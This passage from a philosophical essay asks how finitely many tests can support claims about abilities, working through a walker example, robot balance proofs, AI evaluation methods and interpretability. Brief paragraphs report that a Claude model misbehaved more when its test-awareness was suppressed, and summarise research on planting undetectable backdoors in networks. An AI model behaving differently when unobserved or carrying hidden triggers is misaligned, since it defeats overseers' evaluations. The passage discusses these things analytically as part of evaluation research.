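Success on an easier walk settles far fewer combinations. If she stays upright with every factor at level 9 out of 10, that settles 9^10 combinations, about 35% of the total. Success with every factor at level 7 settles less than 3%.

Finding exactly where she starts to fall can also take a very large number of tests. With one factor that has ten levels, the tester can keep halving the range and needs at most four tests. With ten such factors, each numbered from 0 to 9, she might fall whenever the levels add up to more than 45. About 432 million combinations add up to exactly 45. Each is easier than any other on some factors and harder on others, so her success on one does not show whether she would succeed on another. A tester who wanted the exact boundary would have to try them all.

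The assumption may also be false. Walking very slowly can be harder than walking at a normal pace, and soles with too much grip catch on carpet. The concrete block with an Achilles' heel is an especially clear exception, because one exact force breaks it but a greater force does not. We need to know why a factor makes walking harder before we can be confident that more of it never helps.

Another way to cover untested cases is to assume that small changes in conditions have small effects. A bare record of falls is little use for this, since staying upright and falling have nothing in between. The tester needs to measure how close the walker came to falling, for example how many more centimetres she could have leaned. Suppose this margin is 4 cm on a slope of 10 degrees and 3 cm on one of 15, and never changes by more than 1 cm per degree. At any slope in between, it is then at least

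(4 + 3 − 1 × 5)/2 = 1 cm,

so two tests cover every slope from 10 to 15 degrees. If the margins had been 2 cm and 1 cm, the same calculation would give −1 cm, and the tester would need to try slopes in between.

But covering ten factors in this way, with ten levels of each, again takes 10 billion tests. Halving the distance between levels multiplies the number of tests by roughly 1,000. Knowing the causal basis helps most when it reduces the number of factors. If load and footwear affected balance only by changing the height of the walker's centre of mass and the grip of her soles, the tester could measure those two quantities instead of trying every combination of bag and shoe.

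### Proofs about walking machines

Mechanics sometimes allows engineers to prove that a machine will stay upright. A simple example is a two-legged robot that has to recover from a push without taking a step. Engineers often model such a robot as a single mass at a constant height h above flat ground, supported by weightless legs. Let x be the horizontal distance of the mass from the ankle, and v its speed. Let p be the point under the foot where the upward force of the ground is centred. The controller can move p by pressing with the toe or the heel. The mass tips away from p with acceleration

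ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/h)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The proof uses the quantity ξ = x + v/ω, which combines position and velocity. From the equation above, ξ changes at the rate ω(ξ − p). If the controller puts p on the same side of the ankle as ξ but further out, ξ moves back towards the ankle. The controller can do this whenever ξ lies over the foot. The mass has velocity ω(ξ − x), so it always moves towards ξ and also comes to rest above the ankle.

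If the foot extends 10 cm in each direction from the ankle and the mass is 1 m above the ground, the robot recovers from every combination of position and speed for which ξ is less than 10 cm from the ankle. When the mass starts directly above the ankle, this includes every push that gives it a speed below about 31 cm per second. We can therefore know how the robot responds to infinitely many pushes without testing any of them.

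This is a simple application of a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in the 1890s. The engineer looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking throughout some region of states until the machine settles. For a walking robot, the quantity might measure how far it is from its regular gait at each step. Computers can search for suitable quantities when the equations are too complicated to solve by hand.

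However, the proof depends on the model, which assumes that the foot does not slip. If the mass is 10 cm to one side of p and 1 m above it, the coefficient of friction has to be at least 0.1. On ice with a coefficient of 0.05, the foot slides and the proof no longer applies. The model also assumes that the controller reacts immediately. If it takes a tenth of a second, during which p stays under the ankle, ξ grows by about 37%, and the robot recovers only if ξ starts within 7.3 cm of the ankle.

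Engineers can allow for errors in the model if they know how large the errors can be. If the combined effect of all errors is never worse than misplacing p by 3 cm, the robot will stay up as long as ξ starts less than 7 cm from the ankle. But they can establish the 3 cm limit only by measuring the robot and the floors. Shi and colleagues' robot sometimes misjudged its orientation by almost three degrees, which in the model above would misplace the mass by about 5 cm, half the length of the foot in front of the ankle.

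### Measuring how the situation affects behaviour

For most behaviour we have nothing like these equations. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that a tester can still learn about untested cases by measuring how an agent's behaviour depends on its situation. They recommend four steps:

1. Specify the system. A language model with a filter that blocks harmful answers is a different system from the model alone, just as a glass in a protective box is different from the glass.
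2. Propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
3. Find a way to measure these features that does not depend on how the system performs.
4. Vary the features and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

The result is an estimate of the function

p(v | π, θ).

Here v stands for the behaviour, π for the features of the situation, and θ for the properties of the system, which the tester holds fixed. For the walker, v might be staying upright, π the slope and the load, and θ her strength and sense of balance.

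Voudouris and colleagues contrast this with reporting an average score on a fixed set of questions. They imagine someone trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. She dips eight makeshift indicators into it, including a piece of chocolate and her own hand. Five of them react, so she concludes that the tea's temperature is 62.5%. This figure tends to rise as the tea gets hotter, but it depends on which indicators she had available and cannot be extended to temperatures outside the range she tested.

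The third step prevents circular reasoning. If a tester calls a floor difficult because many people fell on it, he cannot explain their falls by its difficulty. Adding a few acrobats to the group would also lower the floor's measured difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues make this objection to statistical methods that infer a question's difficulty only from how often AI systems answer it correctly.

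Dispositions can be divided into capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, and propensities, which vary with the incentives to behave in a certain way. For example, the steepness of a ramp affects whether someone can cross it safely, while a prize for crossing it quickly affects how much risk she is inclined to take. In Darley and Batson's experiment, being late changed the students' inclination to help, not their ability.

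Their example of a capability is arithmetic. A tester might vary the number of steps in a calculation, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Ten levels of each give 1,000 combinations, and asking 100 questions per combination would require 100,000 answers, which is feasible for a computer program. The tester could then report, for instance, the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

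Their example of a propensity is less convincing. They call it honesty, but they propose to record whether the system gives instructions that it is not allowed to give. A system could give such instructions without saying anything false, or refuse and lie about its reasons. They suggest varying how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. Varying the signs of monitoring could reveal some effects of evaluation awareness, but only if the system believes that nobody is watching when the tester removes them. They present no data for either example.

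Such a function also makes the choice of measure less important. If a tester finds that a walker stays upright on slopes up to 30 degrees and falls on steeper ones, the result is the same whether the tester describes slopes by angle or by gradient. Anyone who later needs a single success rate can weight the slopes to suit their purpose.

Voudouris and colleagues claim that none of this requires knowledge of a system's inner workings. A tester can find out how hard a blow a glass withstands without knowing anything about molecules. This seems right for the range of cases the tester has tried. But Voudouris and colleagues also hope to extend the results to cases that are too dangerous to test, as engineers estimate a material's strength from safe loads. To do that, the tester has to know that the same pattern continues beyond the tested range.

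Suppose a walker stays upright on 99% of walks on a ramp sloped at 10 degrees and 90% at 20 degrees. A logistic curve, the S-shape that statisticians often fit to such results, predicts 45% at 30 degrees. But if the coefficient of friction between her shoes and the ramp is 0.45, they will slide on anything steeper than about 24 degrees. More walks at 10 and 20 degrees would make the prediction more precise without making it more accurate. A tester who understood friction could find the limit in a minute by putting one of her shoes on a tilting board.

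Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good theory of which features matter for AI systems. We do not know, for example, what makes mathematical problems hard for language models or which cues lead them to deceive. They reply that early makers of thermometers had false theories of heat and still made progress, because they stated their assumptions and corrected them. This is a reason to expect measurement to improve, but until it does, a function that omits an important feature may be badly wrong in new conditions. If lighting matters and all the tests took place in daylight, detailed results for slopes and loads will not show how the walker performs at night.

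They also expect that propensity curves will often rise and then fall, or the reverse, because an incentive can push behaviour either way. If so, testing only the strongest incentive could miss the worst behaviour.

### Looking inside neural networks

Researchers can read every number in a neural network, which makes it much more accessible than a brain, but understanding what the numbers do is difficult. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and explain how they work together. It can support proofs about very small networks, but in 2026 its findings about large networks are mainly hypotheses that still need testing.

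Evidence about how a model computes its answers can help predict how it will handle new cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer, another computed that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produced 95. A model that computes last digits this way should be able to do many sums it has never seen, unlike one that has only memorised answers. But each analysis covered a single prompt, and the researchers found their method illuminating for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

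In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs for tiny networks whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. They did this without running every input, by using what they had learned about how the networks worked. Better understanding allowed shorter proofs. However, small irregularities that they could not explain added up and weakened the guarantees, which would be a much bigger problem in a large model.

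Researchers can also change a network's internal activity and see how its behaviour changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more after Anthropic suppressed its remarks about being tested. This is evidence about how the model might act when it does not suspect a test, which ordinary tests may be unable to provide. The evidence is only as strong as the assumption that the intervention removed the suspicion and changed nothing else.

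Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that this research will succeed. They describe a study of the language model BERT in which one neuron seemed to respond to a particular sort of sentence, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different collection of texts. In another study, researchers took months to find a group of components that helped the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla with one task, and these components explained less of its performance when the format of the questions changed slightly.

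In both examples, an explanation that fitted the inputs examined failed on new ones. Two examples do not show that all such explanations fail, and Hendrycks and Hiscott chose these to support their May 2025 case against the field. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual mechanisms. That may work better, but a pattern that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers in one set of examples also needs checking on others.

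They also argue more generally that a large model takes up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave most of it out. They think the omissions will include the model's responses to unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. This is a serious objection to using such an explanation to support a universal claim. It is much less serious for a claim about most cases, since explaining 99% of a model's behaviour may be enough for a proportional account.

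A tester with unlimited access to a network may still fail to find a weakness that someone has deliberately hidden in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain simple types of network, someone who controls the training can add a secret trigger that changes the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can distinguish such a network from one trained without the trigger, even by inspecting all its weights. This rules out an efficient general method of finding hidden triggers by inspection, though it does not suggest that they arise by accident.

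### Whether mechanisms rest on finite tests too

One could object that the original problem arises again for mechanisms, because we can't learn any more about untested cases from a mechanism than from the tests behind it. We know how glass breaks because people have examined a finite number of pieces, and the same observations fit a rival theory on which the forces between molecules will change next June.

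If the objection is that we can never be certain, it is correct, but it applies equally to every conclusion from experience, so it does not show that knowing the mechanism adds nothing. The tilting board was informative because experiments with tyres, brakes and many other things support the laws of friction. A tester who relies on those laws is using all of that evidence, most of which comes from things other than this walker. The theory that friction will change in June would also have to fit the rest of physics.

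Knowing how a machine divides into parts can also reduce the number of tests. If a robot has ten parts and each can be in ten conditions, testing each part separately takes 100 tests instead of the 10 billion needed to test every combination. But the tester then has to know how the parts affect one another. Shi and colleagues' second robot, for example, fell only when it faced two kinds of disturbance together.

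The objection is strongest when the only evidence for a mechanism is the agent's behaviour in the tests. A physiotherapist who attributes a patient's steady walking to "good balance", with no other evidence of her balance, has learned nothing about how she would walk in untested conditions. Two proposed mechanisms in a language model may likewise predict the same answers to every question asked so far. Researchers can then change one internal component and check whether either mechanism correctly predicts how the answers change. For example, if they disable the pathway that works out last digits, the model should get the last digit wrong but still give an answer of about the right size.

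Experiments like this fall outside Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which covers testers who can observe only behaviour. Two agents that act identically in every test may still differ inside, but this helps a tester only if someone can recognise which differences matter. If an X-ray shows a loose screw in the walker's artificial hip, a surgeon has reason to expect a fall before the walker has stumbled. A normal X-ray is much weaker evidence that she won't fall, because it does not show whether her inner ear is working.

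## Whether the difficulty counts against the accounts

The tester with his dice and the surgeon with her X-ray both draw conclusions about walks that nobody has taken. A critic of the proportional accounts could argue that, if those accounts were true, nobody could know even that a healthy adult can walk:

1. On a proportional account, the ability to walk consists in staying upright in a large enough share of all the relevant possible walks.
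2. Nobody can survey those walks, because there are infinitely many and almost none will ever take place.
3. Nobody can know a fact without surveying the cases that it consists in.
4. Therefore, if the account is true, nobody knows that anyone can walk.
5. But we do know that many people can walk.
6. Therefore the account is false.

Step 5 is hard to give up. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that we rely on knowledge of our own abilities when we make plans. Someone who cannot ride a bicycle does not consider cycling to the office. Even if a well-founded belief is enough for planning, we can replace "know" with "have good reason to believe" throughout the argument, and the new conclusion is at least as hard to accept.

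Step 3 is the weak step. The claim that copper conducts electricity covers every piece of copper, including pieces inside distant planets, and people know it is true without having checked them all. Jansen, in *On Ascribing Dispositions*, makes a similar point about the claims that sugar dissolves in water and that horses can digest hay. He considers how to justify such general statements an old and still intriguing problem, but one that affects all empirical research. If step 3 were true, it would rule out knowledge of most of science as well as knowledge that someone is able to walk.

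Step 3 also fails for shares. Pollsters estimate the share of voters who support a party without asking most of them. Similarly, a tester who sees 29 successes in 29 random walks has good evidence of success in at least 90% of cases.

The critic may answer that voters exist, whereas most possible walks never happen. *Being Known*, a 1999 book by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, deals with this problem. *Peacocke's Theory of Modality* (2002), a review, notes that memory can tell us that something happened, but we still need to explain how we know that something that never happens could have happened. Random sampling partly explains this. Any of the 10 billion combinations could have come up when the tester rolled his dice, and he would then have tried it. The dice determined which walks he tried without regard to how they would end, so those walks are a fair sample of the rest.

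However, the dice set only the ten factors. On Vetter's earlier version of the proportional account, each case is a complete world, including details such as the weather on the far side of the planet. The tester has to assume that such things don't affect the walker's balance. This is a safe assumption, but it rests on what people know about balance and not on his sample.

### What an account still has to explain

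It is not enough to reply that what makes a claim true can differ from what we check. Someone who held that the ability to walk consists in the approval of an undetectable angel could give the same reply when asked how we could know about that approval. We would still want to know why watching people walk is evidence that the angel approves.

Peacocke called this sort of demand the integration challenge. Roca Royes (2020), in *The Integration Challenge*, describes it as the challenge of explaining how we know the truths in a domain in a way that fits what those truths are. Shalkowski treats it as a constraint on any theory's claims about what there is.

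The proportional accounts do better than the angel, since every walk we observe is one of the cases that make up the ability. But hardly anyone samples cases at random, so people must usually know about abilities in some other way. A man may know that his neighbour can walk because he has seen her cross the street a few times in good weather. To explain how he knows, we also have to include what he knows about people in general, such as that those who can cross a street can usually cross a car park. This general knowledge is still evidence about how she would fare in other cases, so it fits a proportional account.

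The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious problem, because without one there is no definite quantity to estimate. If the walker copes with slopes up to 30 degrees out of a possible 45, a tester who weights slopes by angle will find a success rate of about 67%, and one who weights them by gradient will find about 58%. Testing more walks will not remove this difference. If nothing determines which weights are right, neither tester is missing a fact about the walker, and the problem is that the account does not specify which fact it is about.

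A similar difficulty arises in the theory of knowledge. Siscoe, in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, discusses process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If you see a street lamp 50 feet away at night, the process could be described as "seeing large objects from 50 feet", which is reliable, or "seeing from 50 feet at night", which is much less reliable. A reliabilist cannot choose whichever description gives the right verdict, because the theory should determine the verdict. Likewise, a philosopher who chooses weights because they imply that healthy adults can walk has not explained why healthy adults can walk.

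Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, suggests avoiding the measure problem by replacing the infinite set of cases with a finite set in which external circumstances vary as much as possible, and then counting cases. She supports this with an example. Ann loses her temper whenever, and only when, someone shouts at her. Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if both get angry in about the same share of cases, we would call Betty more irascible, because a greater variety of things make her angry.

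Counting is easy once we have the set, but choosing the set can raise the old question again. If we pick ten slopes from 0 to 45 degrees, the walker stays upright on seven when the slopes are equally spaced by angle, but on six when they are equally spaced by gradient. Vetter accepts that several sets may be equally good, and thinks this is harmless as long as they give roughly the same results where we have firm opinions. That seems right for a healthy adult, who would pass on any varied set of everyday surfaces. It also seems right that "can she walk on slopes?" has no definite answer for someone who passes on one set and fails on another. But the range of cases has to be limited before variety can help, because the greatest possible variety would include hurricanes, loose scree and knee-deep mud, where a healthy adult might usually fall.

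### Only the cases that speakers have in mind

Jansen thinks the speakers usually supply the limit. If a local tells a hiker that a small bridge is stable, he means that it will support whatever she is likely to put on it, and she does not conclude that it would support any weight. An army lieutenant who asks whether the bridge is stable needs to know whether it would support a company of infantry marching in step, since rhythmic forces can destroy a bridge that would carry a heavier static load. Jansen concludes that the lieutenant is asking about a different disposition. He rejects the common suggestion that such claims are about normal conditions, because people often want to know about extreme ones.

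In an example that Siscoe takes from John Hawthorne and David Manley, Gulliver calls the chairs in Lilliput very fragile, while the tiny Lilliputians call them sturdy. Both seem to be right, because Gulliver is thinking of what would happen if people his size sat on them.

When a physiotherapist tells a patient's daughter that her mother can walk, they may both be thinking of walking in the mother's flat. The physiotherapist can confirm the claim by watching the mother walk from the bed to the bathroom, the kitchen and the front door, with the lights on and off, and with and without a cup of tea. That makes only 12 kinds of walk, which the mother could try in an afternoon.

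Even so, some cases remain untested, because the mother may be more tired tomorrow. Jansen discusses a similar objection from Nancy Cartwright. If we know only that a bridge would support us at exactly 20°C and one particular air pressure, we can predict almost nothing, because those exact conditions will probably never occur. Jansen replies that we usually ascribe a whole family of dispositions, such as supporting us at any temperature from −60°C to 60°C. But nobody has tested the bridge at every temperature in that range. This matters because, in Jansen's own example, a bridge made of ice would support a car at −20°C but not at 10°C.

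Restricting the cases therefore makes the tester's task smaller and the untested cases more like the tested ones, but he still has to infer how the agent would act in the untested cases. The restriction also depends on a shared purpose. Jansen doubts that context can supply the missing conditions in scientific descriptions, which are not made with a particular action in mind, and he recommends that scientists state the conditions explicitly.

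### What normally happens

In his dissertation, *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions*, Michael Fara proposed an alternative that does not mention shares. On his account, a thing is disposed to M when C if it has some intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. The clause "it Ms when C" is what linguists call a habitual, a sentence such as "Mary smokes when she gets home from work". Habituals can be true despite exceptions, which suits dispositions because they can be masked. Fara's article *Dispositions and habituals* (2005) gives the example of pastries that stay fresh because a baker has lacquered them for the shop window.

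Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, explains Fara's rule that a habitual is true when every exception to it is permissible. If the triggering condition is ever met, only actual cases count. Otherwise, we look at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which it is met. For someone who walks, then, merely possible walks don't count. A person who takes 1,000 walks a year for 70 years takes 70,000 walks, and observers could in principle watch every one.

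To confirm the habitual claim, a tester would watch a series of walks and investigate each fall. Suppose the walker falls on three walks out of 100. If a large dog ran into her legs each time, she still normally stays upright. If she fell on a dry, empty floor for no apparent reason, it is much less clear that she normally stays upright, although her success rate is the same.

The tester needs to know which exceptions are permissible, and Yli-Vakkuri criticizes the account on this point. Saying that every fall is a permissible exception amounts to saying that she stays upright on every walk that isn't one. Fara denies that habituals are conditionals with an added qualification, but Yli-Vakkuri shows that Fara's rule makes them equivalent to "other things being equal, she would stay upright if she walked". We then have to say which other things must be equal. If we can say only that nothing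 may interfere with the disposition, we have to understand the disposition first. Leaving habituals unexplained would not help either, because a disposition can remain when the habitual is false. If Mary's roommates confiscate her cigarettes every evening, she is still disposed to smoke when she gets home, but she no longer does.

Counting only actual walks also seems to go too far. Imagine a patient who takes only two short walks in her life, both on carpet, and would have fallen on any other surface. She stays upright both times because her legs are strong enough for carpet. By Fara's rule, she seems to be disposed to stay upright when she walks. To avoid this result, we would have to count at least some of the walks she never took.

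### What can easily happen

In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter instead drops the stimulus. She thinks a disposition is a kind of possibility, distinguished from other dispositions only by its manifestation. A fragile vase is one that can easily break, whatever might break it. Dictionaries define such words similarly. For example, the Oxford English Dictionary explains "soluble" as capable of being melted or dissolved, with no "if".

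A single case is enough to establish some of these properties. If someone has walked a path, it is walkable, and if a brick has broken, it was breakable. If saying that a toddler can walk means only that walking is possible given her muscles and nerves, her first few steps prove it and untested cases are irrelevant.

A single break does not prove that something is fragile, since steel bridges sometimes break too. Vetter measures how easily an object can break by the share of cases in which it breaks. A fragile object breaks in a few, a robust one stays intact in most, and an unbreakable one stays intact in all. She considers but rejects a measure based on how close the nearest world is in which the object breaks, where closer worlds are those more like some ideal of normality. The drop that breaks the concrete block with an Achilles' heel might be perfectly normal, and the block would then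 count as more fragile than a champagne glass.

Safe walking resembles robustness, since a safe walker is one who does not easily fall. To confirm that someone walks safely, a tester would again have to estimate a share of cases. Because Vetter's view specifies no stimulus, those cases include ones in which the walker is asleep or sitting down, so the share, like a yearly record of falls, depends partly on how much she walks. Vetter's view therefore makes weak claims about walking very easy to know but does not help with the claims that matter to a hospital. Vetter says in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that she does not think doing without the stimulus gives a better framework for explaining abilities as dispositions.

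### How easily a success could have been a failure

Storrs-Fox considers the range of cases close to a particular success, and calls the success fragile if the agent could easily have failed. To measure the fragility of a walk, we set aside the close situations in which the walker intentionally does not walk and find the share of the rest in which she fails. Suppose there are just 100 close situations. In 10 she decides to stay in her chair, in 5 a lapse of attention keeps her from getting up, and in 4 she falls. The walk's fragility is then 9 out of 90, or 10%. The lapses count as failures even though she never tried to walk, which is how Storrs-Fox deals with Emma and the sugar balls.

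He then equates the fallibility of an ability with the fragility of the agent's least fragile success in any realistic situation. If the walker's best corridor walk has a fragility of 1% and her best walk over rough ground 40%, her ability to walk has a fallibility of 1%. He defends this with the example of a golfer who learns an unreliable trick shot. The golfer does not become worse at holing putts, because he can still use his ordinary shot.

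This greatly reduces what a tester has to examine. He can choose the conditions that suit the walker best and repeat the walk with small variations. The timed walk in the clinic, which predicted falls at home badly, would be a sensible test of the ability to walk. Walking over rough ground would be a separate ability with its own test. Establishing that someone is bad at something is harder, because the tester would need to know that she has no better way of doing it, and people sometimes discover odd techniques that work.

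But there are still infinitely many close situations, so the measure problem returns. Storrs-Fox lets context determine which situations are close, adding that they must involve a similar causal process. A golfer's putt is no more fragile because a car nearly hit her on the way to the course. He also suggests that we may need to rely on our judgments about abilities to decide which situations are close. This makes his account less useful to someone who doesn't yet know whether the walker has the ability, though it doesn't make the account false.

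### What the agent does during the walk

Another way to avoid untested cases is to look only at what happens during a movement. *Agentially Controlled Action* argues for this approach to control. Opponents include Harry Frankfurt, who described a driver coasting downhill at just the right speed. She does nothing to the car, but Frankfurt thought she was in control because she was ready to steer or brake if necessary.

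The article's main counterexample is breathing. The brainstem usually regulates it by monitoring the gases in the blood. A person can take over at any moment, and tends to do so when she is short of breath. If readiness to intervene were enough for control, she would control every breath, even in her sleep. The article concludes that agents control a movement only when they intervene in it, often in small ways such as directing their attention or choosing between ways to continue. The driver intervenes by watching her speed and direction. If she closed her eyes or became absorbed in memories of an argument, she would no longer be in control.

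The article also lists posture among the things the body usually regulates by itself, so much of what keeps a walker upright may not be under her control in this sense. A researcher could confirm that she controls a particular walk using evidence from that walk alone, by tracking her gaze, recording activity in her motor cortex and looking for adjustments to her stride.

However, it would be evidence for a different claim. A toddler who concentrates on every step controls her walk but may still fall after two metres, while an adult can cross a familiar room safely without thinking about it. Even for a single walk, the researcher has to show that the walker's attention made a difference, and the natural way to do that is to compare the walk with others in which something distracts her. Shepherd asks how much control she has, as opposed to whether she has any, and the answer again depends on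 her success rate across a set of circumstances.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

So none of these alternatives lets a tester know how the walker would fare in untested cases without inferring it from something else. They differ in which claim they make, and therefore in what counts as evidence:

| Claim about the walker | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| She stays upright on some walks | One walk without help | Knowledge of something that would always make her fall, such as legs that cannot bear her weight |
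| She stays upright on most walks | A high success rate in a random sample, with stated weights | A low success rate in such a sample |
| She normally stays upright | A series of walks in which every fall has an excuse that the tester listed beforehand | A fall with no such excuse |
| She stays upright on every walk | Knowledge of how she keeps her balance that covers the whole range of walks | One fall |

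The entries in the last column are less straightforward than they look. Jansen notes that someone convinced that a thing has a disposition can respond to a failure by concluding that the conditions were wrong. This can be a good way to discover the right conditions, but if they do this after every failure, nothing will refute their claim.

The same success rate can also have different explanations. Jansen describes aspirin as a drug that fails in a certain share of cases. He suggests that it reliably works in people who have the right chemical receptors, which would explain why it almost always works for some people and never for others. Saying that each pill has a certain chance of working would not explain this. Similarly, a walker who falls on 10% of her walks may be equally likely to fall each time, or may fall only on days when her inner ear troubles her. The tester can tell which is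 true by repeating walks under the same conditions.

### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence we should demand depends partly on what happens if we are wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide when the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough, because no evidence proves it completely. We would want far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. A physiotherapist could follow his advice by giving a patient an estimated risk, but someone would still have to decide whether the patient goes home.

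Let B be the benefit of going home tonight if all goes well, L the harm if she falls, and p the probability that she falls. Going home is better than staying if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which means that p must be below

B/(B + L).

If a fall would be 9 times as bad as a safe night at home would be good, the risk of a fall, p, has to be below 10%. For 99 times it has to be below 1%, and for 999 times below 0.1%. Suppose the walker makes only one trip tonight, and the physiotherapist draws her test walks from the kinds of trip the walker might make. The physiotherapist would need 29, 299 and 2,995 walks respectively, all without a fall, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below these limits. The number of tests needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the harm. An alarm that brings help quickly might reduce the harm of a fall to a tenth, and so reduce the number of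 tests to about a tenth, without making the walker any steadier.

The harm can also vary from case to case. Suppose that 2% of her walks are on stairs, that she is equally likely to fall on any walk, and that a fall on the stairs is 100 times as harmful as one elsewhere. The stairs then account for about two thirds of the expected harm, so a tester who wants to prevent injuries should give them much more attention than a tester who wants to know how often she falls. Weighting cases by harm is sensible for making a decision, but it is a poor way to define her ability, because a thick carpet at the foot of the stairs would change the weights without changing her ability.

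High stakes do not always call for more of the same evidence. A hiker who wants to be especially sure that the bridge will hold her can watch more hikers cross, but the lieutenant could watch thousands of them and still not know whether it would survive his soldiers marching in step.

Mistakes in the other direction have costs too, because a patient whom a hospital wrongly keeps in bed loses strength.
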